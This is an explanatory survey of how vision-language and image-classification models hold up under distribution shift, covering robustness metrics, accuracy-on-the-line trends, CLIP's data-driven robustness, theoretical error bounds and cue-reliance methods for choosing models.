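# Robustness of multimodal reasoning models under distribution shift: what benchmark results do and do not show about generalisation

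## What distribution shift means for models that reason over images

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to read charts, describe photographs, extract figures from scanned documents and solve geometry problems from a diagram. Developers compare the models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers, and report the percentage that each model gets right. Users' images rarely look quite like those in the benchmark or the training data. A difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is tested or used on is called distribution shift. *Shift Happens*, a short abstract by Ni and Goyal for an event at the machine-learning conference ICML, states the common worry that multimodal models do well on curated benchmarks but often fail unpredictably in the real world. How well a benchmark score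 predicts such failures depends on how developers build and train the models, and on what has shifted.

### How developers build and train a VLM

Most current VLMs have three parts. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory textbook, lists them as a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two, which engineers usually call the connector. A typical encoder cuts the image into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers. Further layers adjust each square's numbers in light of all the others. The connector then converts the result into the form in which the language model receives words. From there the language model produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image, the question and the tokens so far:

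p(answer | image, question) = p(t₁ | image, question) × p(t₂ | t₁, image, question) × …

Qwen3-VL, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, follows this plan. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes its connector as a small two-layer network that compresses each 2-by-2 block of visual features into a single token. Such compression matters for robustness because if the encoder and connector lose the exact height of a bar in a chart, the language model cannot recover it by reasoning more carefully.

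Training starts from an existing encoder and language model. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual next steps as fitting the connector, training all the parts on instructions, and then applying reinforcement learning. The Qwen Team added a great deal of image-text pretraining before instruction training. They first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text in images. They then trained all three parts together on roughly 2.1 trillion tokens, including web documents, textbook exercises, video and plain text.

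The Qwen Team then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training the models to imitate about 1.2 million worked examples. Next, the models learned from the outputs of stronger models, and then the team applied reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a problem several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. For the reasoning part of this stage, the team kept only about 30,000 problems, all with answers that a rule or a program could check.

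The training stages differ greatly in size. *LoopVL* (2026) describes a smaller research model trained on 16.81 billion tokens in SFT and 0.006 billion in RL, a ratio of about 2,800 to one. Anyone who credits RL with a new ability therefore has to consider how much the earlier stages had already covered.

A multimodal reasoning model is a VLM trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Alibaba releases Qwen3-VL in a "thinking" version, which writes such steps, and an "instruct" version without that training. For the largest model, the thinking version scores 74.6 on MathVision, a set of maths problems with diagrams, and the instruct version scores 66.5. Both score 90.3 on ChartQA, which asks questions about charts. On BLINK, whose questions require comparing several images, the thinking version scores lower, at 67.1 against 70.7. Training for long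 reasoning seems to help with multi-step maths but, at least here, to do little for reading charts. The two versions also learned from different fine-tuning examples, so the eight-point gap on MathVision does not isolate the effect of writing out the steps.

### One chart question under three shifts

If x is the input (an image with a question) and y is the correct answer, the distribution of a dataset can be written as p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x). Here p(x) describes how often each input occurs, and p(y | x) is the rule that links an input to its correct answer. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language models, classifies shifts by which factor changes. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the rule stays the same.

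Blurring a chart is a covariate shift because it changes the image but not the correct answer. For example, if a bar chart of a shop's sales from January to May shows the biggest monthly rise in April, April is still the answer when the image is blurred. *Losing the Plot* (Shin, Sampson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test, with 100 multiple-choice questions that asked for the false statement about a chart. Strong defocus blur reduced the number of correct answers from 88 to 50 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 70 to 54 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced both.

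This definition stops working if the blur hides the bars altogether, because April remains the official answer but the image no longer supports it. The sensible response is then to ask for a better copy. GPT-4o asked for clarification or flagged the image quality in 20 of the strongly blurred cases, and Gemini did so in 11. *CHAOS* (Moured, Chen and colleagues, 2025) based its distortion levels on tests with 42 people. At the "easy" level, at least 90% of participants could still read the chart. The "hard" level is the strongest distortion at which at least one person answered correctly, so a model that fails there may be doing no worse than most humans.

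A model might instead be given a hospital chart of one patient's creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, over five days and asked on which day it rose most. The arithmetic is the same as for the sales chart, but the labels, the units, the usual look of the chart and the background knowledge that helps in reading it are different. This is a domain shift, a change of subject matter or image source. Moving from photographs to radar images is another example. Researchers commonly treat domain shift as a kind of covariate shift, which is correct for this question. It would not be correct if the question were whether the trend is good news, because a rising line is good for sales and bad for creatinine. The 2022 review makes the same point with the phrase "it doesn't run", which means different things in reviews of software and mascara.

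In a format shift, the model might receive the sales figures as a table and have to write down the month, with no options to choose from. The underlying task is the same, but the model no longer needs to judge the heights of bars, which should help. It also loses the options, from which pure guessing would earn 25%. The score could rise or fall, and we couldn't tell from the score alone which change was responsible.

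Representation alone can affect performance considerably. Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026), in *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, trained models on the same mazes either as pictures or as text, and the text versions consistently did better. The scoring rule is part of the format too, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats it as part of the distribution on which a language model is tested. ChartQA's usual rule tolerates a 5% error in numerical answers, so an answer of 104 where the chart shows 100 earns full marks under that rule but none under exact matching.

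Ordinary use tends to mix the three kinds of shift. For example, a doctor might photograph a hospital chart at an angle and ask an open question about it. In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a shift along several dimensions at once "compositional".

### Out of distribution relative to what

Test data is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as some reference set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. This distinction was easy to apply when researchers trained a model on ImageNet, a labelled collection of mostly photographs, and tested it on sketches, but web-scale training data has made it much harder. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examines 200 million web images of the kind used to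 train CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. At least 7.9% of them, about 16 million, were drawings, paintings and other renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. CLIP did noticeably worse on renditions when the researchers trained it on natural images alone, which shows that much of its apparent generalisation to a new domain came from training on renditions.

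Researchers could inspect the data in that case, but they cannot for most leading VLMs. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that closed training data leaves no direct way to collect images from outside it. The older method of testing on a category the model has never seen also fails, because web data has no fixed list of categories. Researchers usually assume that the test and training data differ without checking, which the 2022 review calls "assumed shift".

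An outsider can't easily tell how unusual the blurred sales chart would be for Qwen3-VL. The model's training data includes 3 million PDFs from a public web crawl and 4 million internal documents. Some of these presumably contain badly scanned charts, and some contain medical ones, but nobody outside the company can count them.

Models are also trained in stages, each with its own data distribution. Wang and colleagues define OOD separately for each stage, since an input can resemble the pretraining data but not the fine-tuning data. Their example is a coding request in an unusual format. A model that fails on it may have the necessary knowledge but not follow the instruction, which calls for a different remedy than a lack of knowledge.

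Authors therefore choose a reference set that they can inspect. Three choices are common, and each gives "out-of-distribution" a different meaning.

One way to define distribution shift is relative to the fine-tuning set. Neuhaus and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 mazes between 3×3 and 6×6 cells, and classed mazes from 7×7 to 10×10 as out-of-distribution (OOD). But the start and goal of a large maze can be so close together that the whole solution would fit inside a small one. The team therefore added a harder set in which the two are at least six cells apart in one direction, farther than in any training maze. The comparison is exact, but it covers only the last stage of training, and the pretraining data may have included mazes of any size.

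Other authors define distribution shift relative to the data-selection pipeline. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (DatologyAI Team, 2026) comes from a company whose business is data curation, which means choosing, filtering, mixing and synthesising training data. The paper sorts 20 public benchmarks by whether their type of task guided the team's curation. The eleven whose task type did, including ChartQA, count as in-distribution (ID). The other nine count as out-of-distribution (OOD), even where they test similar skills. A gain on one of the nine is evidence that the team did not simply tune its data to that benchmark. It is weaker evidence that the benchmark contained anything new to the model, because the source collection already covered documents, charts, maths and everyday photographs.

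A standard benchmark can also serve as the reference, whatever the model was trained on. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) compares accuracy on a benchmark's clean images with accuracy on 133 altered versions: 42 kinds of corruption at three strengths, plus seven changes with no strength levels. Much of this method's appeal is that it also works for closed models. In a variant, Lin and colleagues used several CLIP-type models to search a public image collection for objects that have little to do with the main scene or appear in an unusual form. People then checked the selection, which yielded about 40,000 yes-or-no questions. This procedure selects images that existing models handle badly, but those images may be hard for reasons other than being new.

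The blurred sales chart could be out of distribution for a team that starts from clean benchmark images but in distribution for DatologyAI, whose curation drew on chart questions. A claim of out-of-distribution generalisation means little unless the paper names the reference set.

### Measuring the fall

The absolute drop, the simplest measure, is accuracy on the reference data minus accuracy on the shifted data, in percentage points (pp). The relative drop is the absolute drop divided by accuracy on the reference data. *BRUCE* (2026), a robustness benchmark for scientific images, defines it as 1 − (accuracy after the change ÷ accuracy before). Worst-case accuracy is the lowest score across all the conditions or groups in a test, though some papers report the largest drop instead.

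These measures can disagree about which of two models is more robust. Suppose blur is the harshest condition in a test, and it lowers model A's score from 80% to 60% and model B's from 50% to 45%. Model A still scores higher under blur, but its score drops more.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean charts | 80% | 50% | A |
| Absolute drop | 20 pp | 5 pp | B |
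| Relative drop | 25% | 10% | B |
| Worst-case accuracy | 60% | 45% | A |

B's accuracy falls less when charts are blurred, but A is the better choice for reading blurred charts because it still answers 15 more questions in every hundred correctly. A weak model's accuracy also has less room to fall. On four-option questions, a model that ignored the chart entirely would score about 25% with or without the blur, and so would show no drop.

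The conflict appears in tests by Shin and colleagues, where strong random noise lowered Gemini's score by 21 points and GPT-4o's by 11, yet Gemini still scored higher, 67 to 59. A strong change in brightness lowered both scores by 7 points, which is 8% of Gemini's clean score and 10% of GPT-4o's. The difference between those percentages is too small to be meaningful, because with a 100-question test, random variation in which questions were chosen gives each score a standard error of three to five points.

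Moured and colleagues argue that equal drops from different starting points are not equivalent, and they propose a score that combines relative and absolute performance. By their formula, a fall from 80% to 70% counts as more robust than a fall from 60% to 50%. The formula gives 0.78 for A and 0.80 for B, the two invented models, which nearly hides a contrast that is clear from the separate figures. Moured and colleagues describe 1 as the score of a model that loses nothing, but a model that stays at 50% scores only 0.83. Where results for many models exist, researchers can also measure effective robustness, which is how much better a model does on shifted data than its reference accuracy would predict.

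### From a higher score to better reasoning

Suppose a developer adds a round of RL and the model's score on a chart benchmark climbs from 80% to 85%. The tempting inference runs from "the score rose" to "the model reasons better in general". For it to hold, the gain has to come from reasoning, and it has to carry over to images, subjects and formats that the developer did not train for. Other explanations fit the same five points:

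- Shortcuts: the model uses a cue that gives the right answer without the ability under test, such as a habit among question writers of making the correct option the longest.
- Contamination: the training data contained the test questions, the images or close copies of them.
- Familiarity with the format: the model has become better at this style of question and answer.
- Better perception: the model reads labels and bar heights more accurately and reasons as it did before.
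- Noise: another training run or another sample of questions would have given a different score.

Researchers have encountered several of these in practice. The 2022 review describes models that judged whether one sentence follows from another after reading only the second, because they could infer the answer from its wording. The Qwen Team discarded visual maths problems from their reasoning data if another model could solve them without the picture. When auditors run the same check on a benchmark, they call the result a blind baseline. As for noise, the DatologyAI Team trained their uncurated comparison model several times with different random seeds, and its scores for a given capability had a standard deviation of 2.47 points. Two runs of the same recipe could easily differ by half the imagined gain.

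Changing the sales chart question could help separate some of these explanations. A gain that comes from reading bars more accurately should shrink when the model gets the same figures as a table. Practice with lettered options no longer helps when the model has to write the month itself, and a memorised answer doesn't help on a new chart with different sales. If the gain remains in all three tests and also appears on hospital charts, better reasoning about charts becomes the most likely explanation. Finding out whether the model also reasons better about geometry or maps would take a separate test.

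## Accuracy before and after a shift across many models

Researchers have compared far more image classifiers than VLMs under distribution shift. An image classifier picks one label for a picture from a fixed list. Researchers usually plot each model as a point, with its accuracy on a reference test on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on a shifted test on the vertical axis. In many cases the points lie almost on a line, so a model's benchmark score could help a buyer estimate its performance on other data.

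### A line through hundreds of models

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 classifiers in 213 conditions. Their reference was the test set of ImageNet, whose training set has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. Other researchers had built new test sets that reuse those classes, and five of them recur throughout this debate:

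| Test set | How it differs from ImageNet |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible |
| ObjectNet | Objects against random backgrounds, rotated and seen from unusual viewpoints |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that one particular classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong |

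Taori and colleagues fitted a line relating ImageNet accuracy to shifted accuracy across the 78 classifiers trained only on ImageNet with no special robustness method. The r², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, was 1.00 (after rounding) on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet. Every one of these models scored lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. People do about equally well on both datasets, so the new photographs are not simply harder for everyone.

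*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 trained models and to tasks outside ImageNet. The r² between accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and accuracy on a later reproduction of it was 0.997 across 1,060 models. It was 0.984 across 162 models trained on satellite images taken up to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018. On CIFAR-10, old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as deep networks. Training for longer, or on more data from the same source, only moved a model along the line.

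The line is straight only when the axes are rescaled. Miller and colleagues convert each accuracy with the probit function, which gives the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2, so a step from 84% to 97.7% counts about as much as one from 50% to 84%. Taori and colleagues use the logit, a closely related function.

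Some shifts produce no such line. Camelyon17, for example, tests whether models can detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that is absent from the training data. Models that scored 95% on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. The score on familiar hospitals was therefore almost useless for choosing among good models.

Plotted against ImageNet accuracy, accuracy on ImageNet-A follows a bent line. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, and above that level each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The bend arises because its makers used existing models to select difficult images. Taori and colleagues conclude that such filtering does not necessarily make a test harder for later models. The same caution applies to OODBench, whose makers also used existing models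 to find difficult images.

### Effective robustness

If accuracy on shifted data rises with reference accuracy anyway, a better score on shifted data is not in itself evidence of robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness, written ρ, as the part that the line does not predict:

ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − β(Acc_ref(f))

Here f is the model and β is the baseline function, which predicts an ordinary model's shifted accuracy from its reference accuracy. On the plot, ρ is the model's height above the line.

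For example, ordinary ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, so a model with 75% on ImageNet should score about 63% on ImageNetV2. If it scores 69% instead, its effective robustness is 69 − 63 = 6 points. If we assume for simplicity that the line has a slope of 1 in probit units, an ordinary model with 85% on ImageNet should score about 76% on ImageNetV2. Its effective robustness is zero, even though it scores 7 points higher on ImageNetV2 than the first model.

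As with the invented models A and B earlier, the less robust model is still the better choice for practical use. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher testing whether a training method helps with the shift itself. It can still mislead, because a method might raise it by lowering reference accuracy. Taori and colleagues found this in models trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to cause errors. On neighbouring video frames, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but scored 8.5 points lower on the difficult frames than comparable models without that training. Taori and colleagues call this difference relative robustness, and argue that a useful method should improve both kinds of robustness.

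By this standard, few methods helped with naturally occurring shifts. Resistance to artificial corruptions such as blur and noise correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (r = 0.24). The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which gave the best models one or two points on ImageNetV2. However, one model trained on 300 million images was still slightly below the line.

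### What made CLIP look robust

CLIP seemed to break this pattern. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images paired with text from the web. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with a short description of each class, so it can classify ImageNet images without training on ImageNet, which researchers call zero-shot use. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reported that zero-shot CLIP reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%. On ImageNetV2, its accuracy dropped by about 6 points, compared with 12 for ordinary models.

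Radford and colleagues reasoned that a model never trained on ImageNet cannot learn patterns that hold only in ImageNet, so its accuracy should fall less when those patterns disappear. But CLIP also differed from earlier classifiers in the amount and variety of its data, its use of language and its training objective. Any of these could have been responsible, and many readers credited language.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of language from that of the training images. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs from the photo site Flickr. They then trained one model on images with this text, as in CLIP, and another on the same images with class labels. The model trained with text fell roughly on the line for ordinary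 ImageNet models, so language added no robustness when the images stayed the same.

Fang and colleagues also ran the comparison in the other direction. They took about 15 million captioned web images, searched the captions for class names and discarded the rest of the text. A plain classifier trained on these labels performed about as well as a CLIP model trained on the same images. They conclude that the variety of the training images caused almost all of CLIP's robustness. Language helped indirectly, because captions let researchers use web images that nobody has labelled.

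The text-trained ImageNet model reached at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so the comparison only covers a range far below CLIP's own accuracy. Later work still agrees with the result. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP models trained on several web collections are robust to the ImageNet shifts, while those trained on the captioned ImageNet photographs are not. Fine-tuning a robust CLIP model on ImageNet lowers its robustness without removing it. CLIP's advantage is also narrower than the early results suggested. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP beats standard models on natural shifts but generally not on the other shifts in its benchmark.

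If CLIP's training data made the difference, it may be because that data included the test images or very similar ones. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2023) checked this for an open version of CLIP trained on the public dataset LAION-400M. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training images, correctly classifying 35% of those with no close counterpart and up to 69% of those with a near-identical one.

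The correlation may arise because familiar sketches are also easier, so the team tested the effect of similarity by retraining CLIP. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. By this measure, the remaining collection was no closer to the test set than ImageNet is. CLIP models trained on the remaining images did somewhat worse on some benchmarks, but their overall performance stayed high. Near-copies of the test images therefore account for only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

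The team measured similarity with a CLIP model, so the deletion could have missed images that a person would find similar to a test image but CLIP represents as different. More importantly, it left in many drawings and paintings that were not too close to any test image. Removing all renditions did hurt performance in the 2024 experiment described earlier, so CLIP needed sketches in its training data, though not these particular ones. Whether that counts as generalisation depends on whether the test images are compared with the individual training images or with the range of styles among them.

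### VLMs on the same plot

A VLM typically contains a CLIP-type encoder, so it might inherit the encoder's robustness, improve on it or lose some of it. *VLM Robustness*, a preliminary research blog from 2025, compares over 60 VLMs with over 60 visual encoders on ImageNet and its variants. Each test set had 5,000 questions, each with five labels to choose from. When the four wrong labels were random, most models scored near the ceiling. The researchers therefore made two other versions, one with wrong labels close in meaning to the right one and one with labels of images that look similar. These two versions gave much the same results.

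On a plot of accuracy before and after the shift, the VLMs and the encoders each formed a line. On average, the VLMs were closer to the diagonal, where the two accuracies are equal. A VLM's robustness seemed to depend most on its encoder. VLMs built on SigLIP, a more recent relative of CLIP, were more robust than those built on CLIP.

The researchers then investigated why VLMs do better than encoders. Changing the prompt wording, the image resolution or the language model altered the scores, but the points stayed on the same line. Training a CLIP model on the VLMs' instruction data did not bring it to the VLM line, whereas a VLM needed only about 1,000 steps of instruction training to get there. In the blog, the researchers tentatively suggest that training on questions teaches a model to pick out the visual evidence relevant to the question, and that this carries over better to new images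 than whatever helps in matching captions. In support, they report that a model trained to match images with answers to questions lay on the VLM line, while one trained to match images with captions lay on the CLIP line.

This explanation is an interesting lead, but only a few follow-up runs support it and the work is unfinished. It also concerns naming the object in a picture. A model could lie on a good line relating accuracy before and after a shift on that task, and still go wrong partway through a six-step geometry problem.

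In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared 26 methods, including zero-shot use of CLIP and the VLM LLaVA, on 168 pairs of source and target data. Both models did well on simple synthetic images even under a shift, but much worse on complex real-world ones. A small drop in object-naming accuracy between two easy tests may therefore be weak evidence of how a model will do on harder material.

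### Why lines appear, and when they should break

Nothing in the definition of accuracy forces the points onto a line. Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a deliberately simple case. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and the correct label y is +1 or −1. Inputs cluster around the point μ when the label is +1 and around −μ when it is −1, with random noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. The classifier is a list of weights θ, and it answers with the sign of θ·x, the weighted sum of the inputs. With this set-up, its reference accuracy satisfies

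probit(Acc_ref) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

The right-hand side is the strength of the signal that the classifier picks up, divided by the noise. The shift then changes three things. It multiplies the signal μ by a factor α, adds a push of size β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the noise by γ. (This β is a number in the model and has nothing to do with the baseline function above.) Substituting the new values gives

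probit(Acc_shift) = (α/γ) × probit(Acc_ref) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ and depends on the classifier only through its reference accuracy. The second term could push each classifier off the line by a different amount, but it is tiny when d is large, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to any direction fixed beforehand. The overlap between the two directions shrinks roughly as 1/√d. In the simulation by Miller and colleagues, d was 100,000, so the overlap would typically be about 0.003.

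The simulation used α = 0.7 and γ = 1, so the shift weakens the signal by 30% and leaves the noise unchanged. A classifier with 84% accuracy on the reference data (probit 1) should then score about 76% on the shifted data, and one with 97.7% (probit 2) should score about 92%. Better classifiers lose fewer points, even though the shift affects the signal and noise equally for all of them.

The 2025 blog uses a related derivation in which the slope also depends on the training data. The slope is determined by how closely the direction learned in training matches the useful direction in each test set, and by how noisy each test set is. The amount of training data and the details of the algorithm cancel out. This matches researchers' observations that more data from the same source moves a model along its line, and that data from a different source, as with CLIP, can put it on another line.

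The derivation assumes, among other things, that the classifiers have learned nothing about the direction of the shift, so the line may not hold for models pretrained on other data. A model already trained on sketches, for example, has learned something about how sketches differ from photographs, and can lie above the line. In practice, the effect of pretraining varied with the task. Classifiers pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned stayed on the usual line for the CIFAR-10 reproduction and the satellite images, but not for photographs from wildlife cameras.

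The line should also fail if the shift changes the shape of the noise as well as its amount, since some classifiers depend more than others on the directions that become noisier. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. The fit was poor (r² = 0.44) when they added noise of equal strength in every direction, but much better (r² = 0.93) when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images. This is fairly good evidence for the simple model, because it predicted which of two similar corruptions would preserve the line.

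The line can also slope downwards. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy training data combined with nuisance features, which carry no real information about the answer, can be enough to cause this. A model that uses those features to fit the noise can score higher on reference data but lower when the features change. They prove this for linear classifiers and observe that shortcuts can have the same effect.

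### Upper limits on the loss

Older theory asks for a guarantee: how much accuracy can a model lose, at worst, when the data changes? Ben-David and colleagues gave the classical answer for classifiers. In its standard form it reads

target error ≤ source error + ½ d(source, target) + λ

Here the source is the reference data and the target is the shifted data. The distance d measures how much the rate of disagreement between two models of the same type can differ between the two sets of inputs. It is large if some pair of models mostly agrees on one set and mostly disagrees on the other. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single model of that type could reach on both sets. If λ is high, a small d does not guarantee low error on the shifted data.

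Such bounds are too loose to predict the linear trends in accuracy. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler version, in which the difference between the two accuracies cannot exceed the distance between the distributions. If that distance is 0.3, a model with 75% accuracy on the reference data could score anywhere from 45% to 100% on the shifted data. The observed points sit in a narrow band well below the diagonal, and the bound does not explain why the band is narrow or why it lies so far below.

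Measuring agreement between models has proved more useful than using it to derive bounds. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that, like accuracy, the rate at which pairs of classifiers give the same answer on shifted data can be linearly related to the rate on reference data. Where both linear relationships hold, researchers can estimate accuracy on unlabelled images, because measuring agreement doesn't require correct answers.

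Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, derived a bound for VLMs that write free answers. They start from mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about the query (the image and question) from the response. Medical queries may allow less varied answers than everyday ones, so the raw quantity is not comparable between domains. They therefore subtract the mutual information between the same queries and the reference answers, and call the result effective mutual information, or EMI. The loss under a shift is the EMI on the reference data minus the EMI on the new data. If the shift changes only how often images and questions occur, the bound is

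loss in EMI ≤ Ĥ × (√JS(images) + √JS(questions)) + 8Δ^¼

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. The terms of the two bounds differ a good deal in what a researcher needs to measure them:

| Term | Meaning | What it takes to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | Share of wrong answers on the reference data | Labelled reference data |
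| d | Largest possible difference in how two models disagree on the two sets | Unlabelled inputs, but only approximately for large networks |
| λ | Lowest combined error of any one model on both sets | Labelled data from both sets |
| JS(images), JS(questions) | How far the images and the questions have changed | Unlabelled inputs and a statistical estimator |
| Ĥ | Largest combined uncertainty about the correct answer and the model's answer to any one query | The model's part is accessible if it reveals its probabilities; the correct answers' part is not |
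| Δ | How far the model's overall mix of answers differs from the reference answers, on both sets | Reference answers for both sets |

A more general version of the bound adds terms for changes in which questions accompany which images and for changes in the correct answer to a given query. The second term would apply if the charts changed from sales to creatinine, because the correct answer to "Is this rising line good news?" would usually change from yes to no.

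Oh and colleagues tested the simpler bound on four LLaVA models under 34 synthetic shifts, such as blur and typing errors, and 27 natural ones, which combined unfamiliar photographs with questions in other languages. The estimated loss correlated with the estimated bound at 0.75 for the synthetic shifts and 0.57 for the natural ones. The correlations were still moderate when they left out Δ, which cannot be estimated without reference answers. They also had GPT-4 judge the models' responses against reference answers, and its judgements had rank correlations with EMI of between 0.46 and 0.79.

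So the divergences can indicate which of several new datasets is likely to reduce performance more. The bound is much less useful as a guarantee, because even a Δ of 0.01, which is small for this measure, adds 8 × 0.01^¼ ≈ 2.5 to the permitted loss. Another limitation is that EMI measures whether a response is relevant to the query, and a fluent, relevant answer to a chart question can still name the wrong month.

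### When the best model depends on the cue

Accuracy on the line suggests that a single ranking of models holds across many kinds of data. Similarly, Jeon and colleagues found that training methods that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with others. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) report a case in which a single ranking fails. They asked open VLMs yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. In ordinary test sets, the absent objects are random, such as a fork in a living room. In what they call plausible test sets, every question is about an object that the scene suggests, and half of these objects are absent.

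Across 18 models, the rank correlation between error on the ordinary sets and how often a model claimed to see a missing object on a plausible set was −.15, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. With only 18 models this figure is imprecise, so a weak positive relation is possible, but a strong one is not. The two rankings also use different measures, and a model that tends to answer "no" will rarely claim to see a missing object, even if it recognises objects poorly.

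Mohammad and Younis directly measured how much each model relies on accompanying objects to judge whether an object is present. In 100 labelled photographs, they erased an object by digital inpainting and left the objects that usually accompany it. A model that relies on those objects will still classify the erased one as present. Because inpainting can leave traces that cause errors, they also tested each model on an unrelated absent object in the same edited image. Reliance is the error rate on the erased object minus the error rate on the unrelated one. A similar procedure with pasted text measures reliance on writing in the image.

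This gives a simple prediction for a new collection of questions, the target:

predicted error = source error + reliance × share of target questions on which the cue misleads

When there are several cues, each adds its own product. The source error is measured on labelled questions where no cue misleads. A separate detector estimates the share of misleading questions from the unlabelled target images. It is first calibrated on 650 to 1,200 labelled examples from the same image collection. No candidate VLM has to run on the target.

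The choice between InternVL3-14B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B mattered most. InternVL's source error was about 6 points lower, but its reliance on the scene was 21 points higher. If 80% of the questions are misleading, that extra reliance adds 0.8 × 21 ≈ 17 points to InternVL's error relative to Qwen's. After subtracting the 6-point difference in source error, Qwen should do better by about 11 points. InternVL should do better if fewer than roughly 30% of the questions are misleading.

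Mohammad and Younis fixed their predictions before testing them on new images from OpenImages and Objects365, where 80% of the questions were misleading. Choosing the model with the lowest source error meant choosing InternVL every time, with an average error of 30.4%, while choosing the one with the lowest predicted error meant choosing Qwen every time, with an average error of 18.8%. The reduction of 11.6 points is close to the rough calculation above.

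The same prediction failed on new images from COCO, a widely used set of everyday photographs. The method again switched from InternVL to Qwen, but their error rates were 6.6% and 6.4%, a difference well within chance. Mohammad and Younis looked for the reason afterwards and found that COCO's questions contained a misleading cue that rarely misled the models. All 21 candidates answered about 70% of COCO's misleading questions correctly, against 31% on OpenImages. InternVL erred only 3 to 5 points more often than Qwen on these questions. This was cancelled out by its 15 to 18 point advantage on the other fifth of the test, which asked about objects that were present.

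The fall from 30.4% to 18.8% came from a single switch between two models, so the successful test is narrower than that fall might suggest. A much simpler rule, always choosing the model that least often invents objects on the hardest part of POPE (an existing hallucination benchmark), would have led to the same switch. Across 78 test sets with varying shares of misleading questions, however, that fixed choice was on average 4.4 points worse than the best available model, while Shift-Reliance Alignment was 2.2 points worse. If someone can label 650 questions from the target itself, testing the candidates on those works about as well as Shift-Reliance Alignment.

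To study such reversals systematically, Mohammad and Younis released CueDial, a benchmark that varies the share of misleading questions from 0 to 50% while keeping the balance of "yes" and "no" answers fixed. Each model's expected error is then a straight line in that share, and the best model changes where two lines cross. No method of selecting a model did well in all conditions. When pasted text denied that a visible object was there, picking the most confident model gave a result more than 40 points below the best model in the worst case, because misled models remained confident. Shift-Reliance Alignment stayed within 3 points of the best model in that condition, but on photographs with misleading handwritten stickers it did no better than selecting by source error.

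Reliance on the scene was also a poor predictor of reliance on text. The rank correlation was −.34, and the true value could plausibly be zero. "Robust" may be too coarse a description of a VLM, at least for questions of this kind. All these tests use questions about whether an object is present, and nobody has yet shown that the method extends to charts or multi-step problems.

### What released models leave unexplained

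Effective robustness had a clear meaning when the baseline models were trained only on ImageNet. Current VLMs have no such baseline because their training data is mostly undisclosed. A researcher can still fit a line to the released models and measure each one's distance from it, but this only compares VLMs with each other. If all of them had trained on the shifted material, they could all sit on the line, and the comparison would not reveal that exposure.

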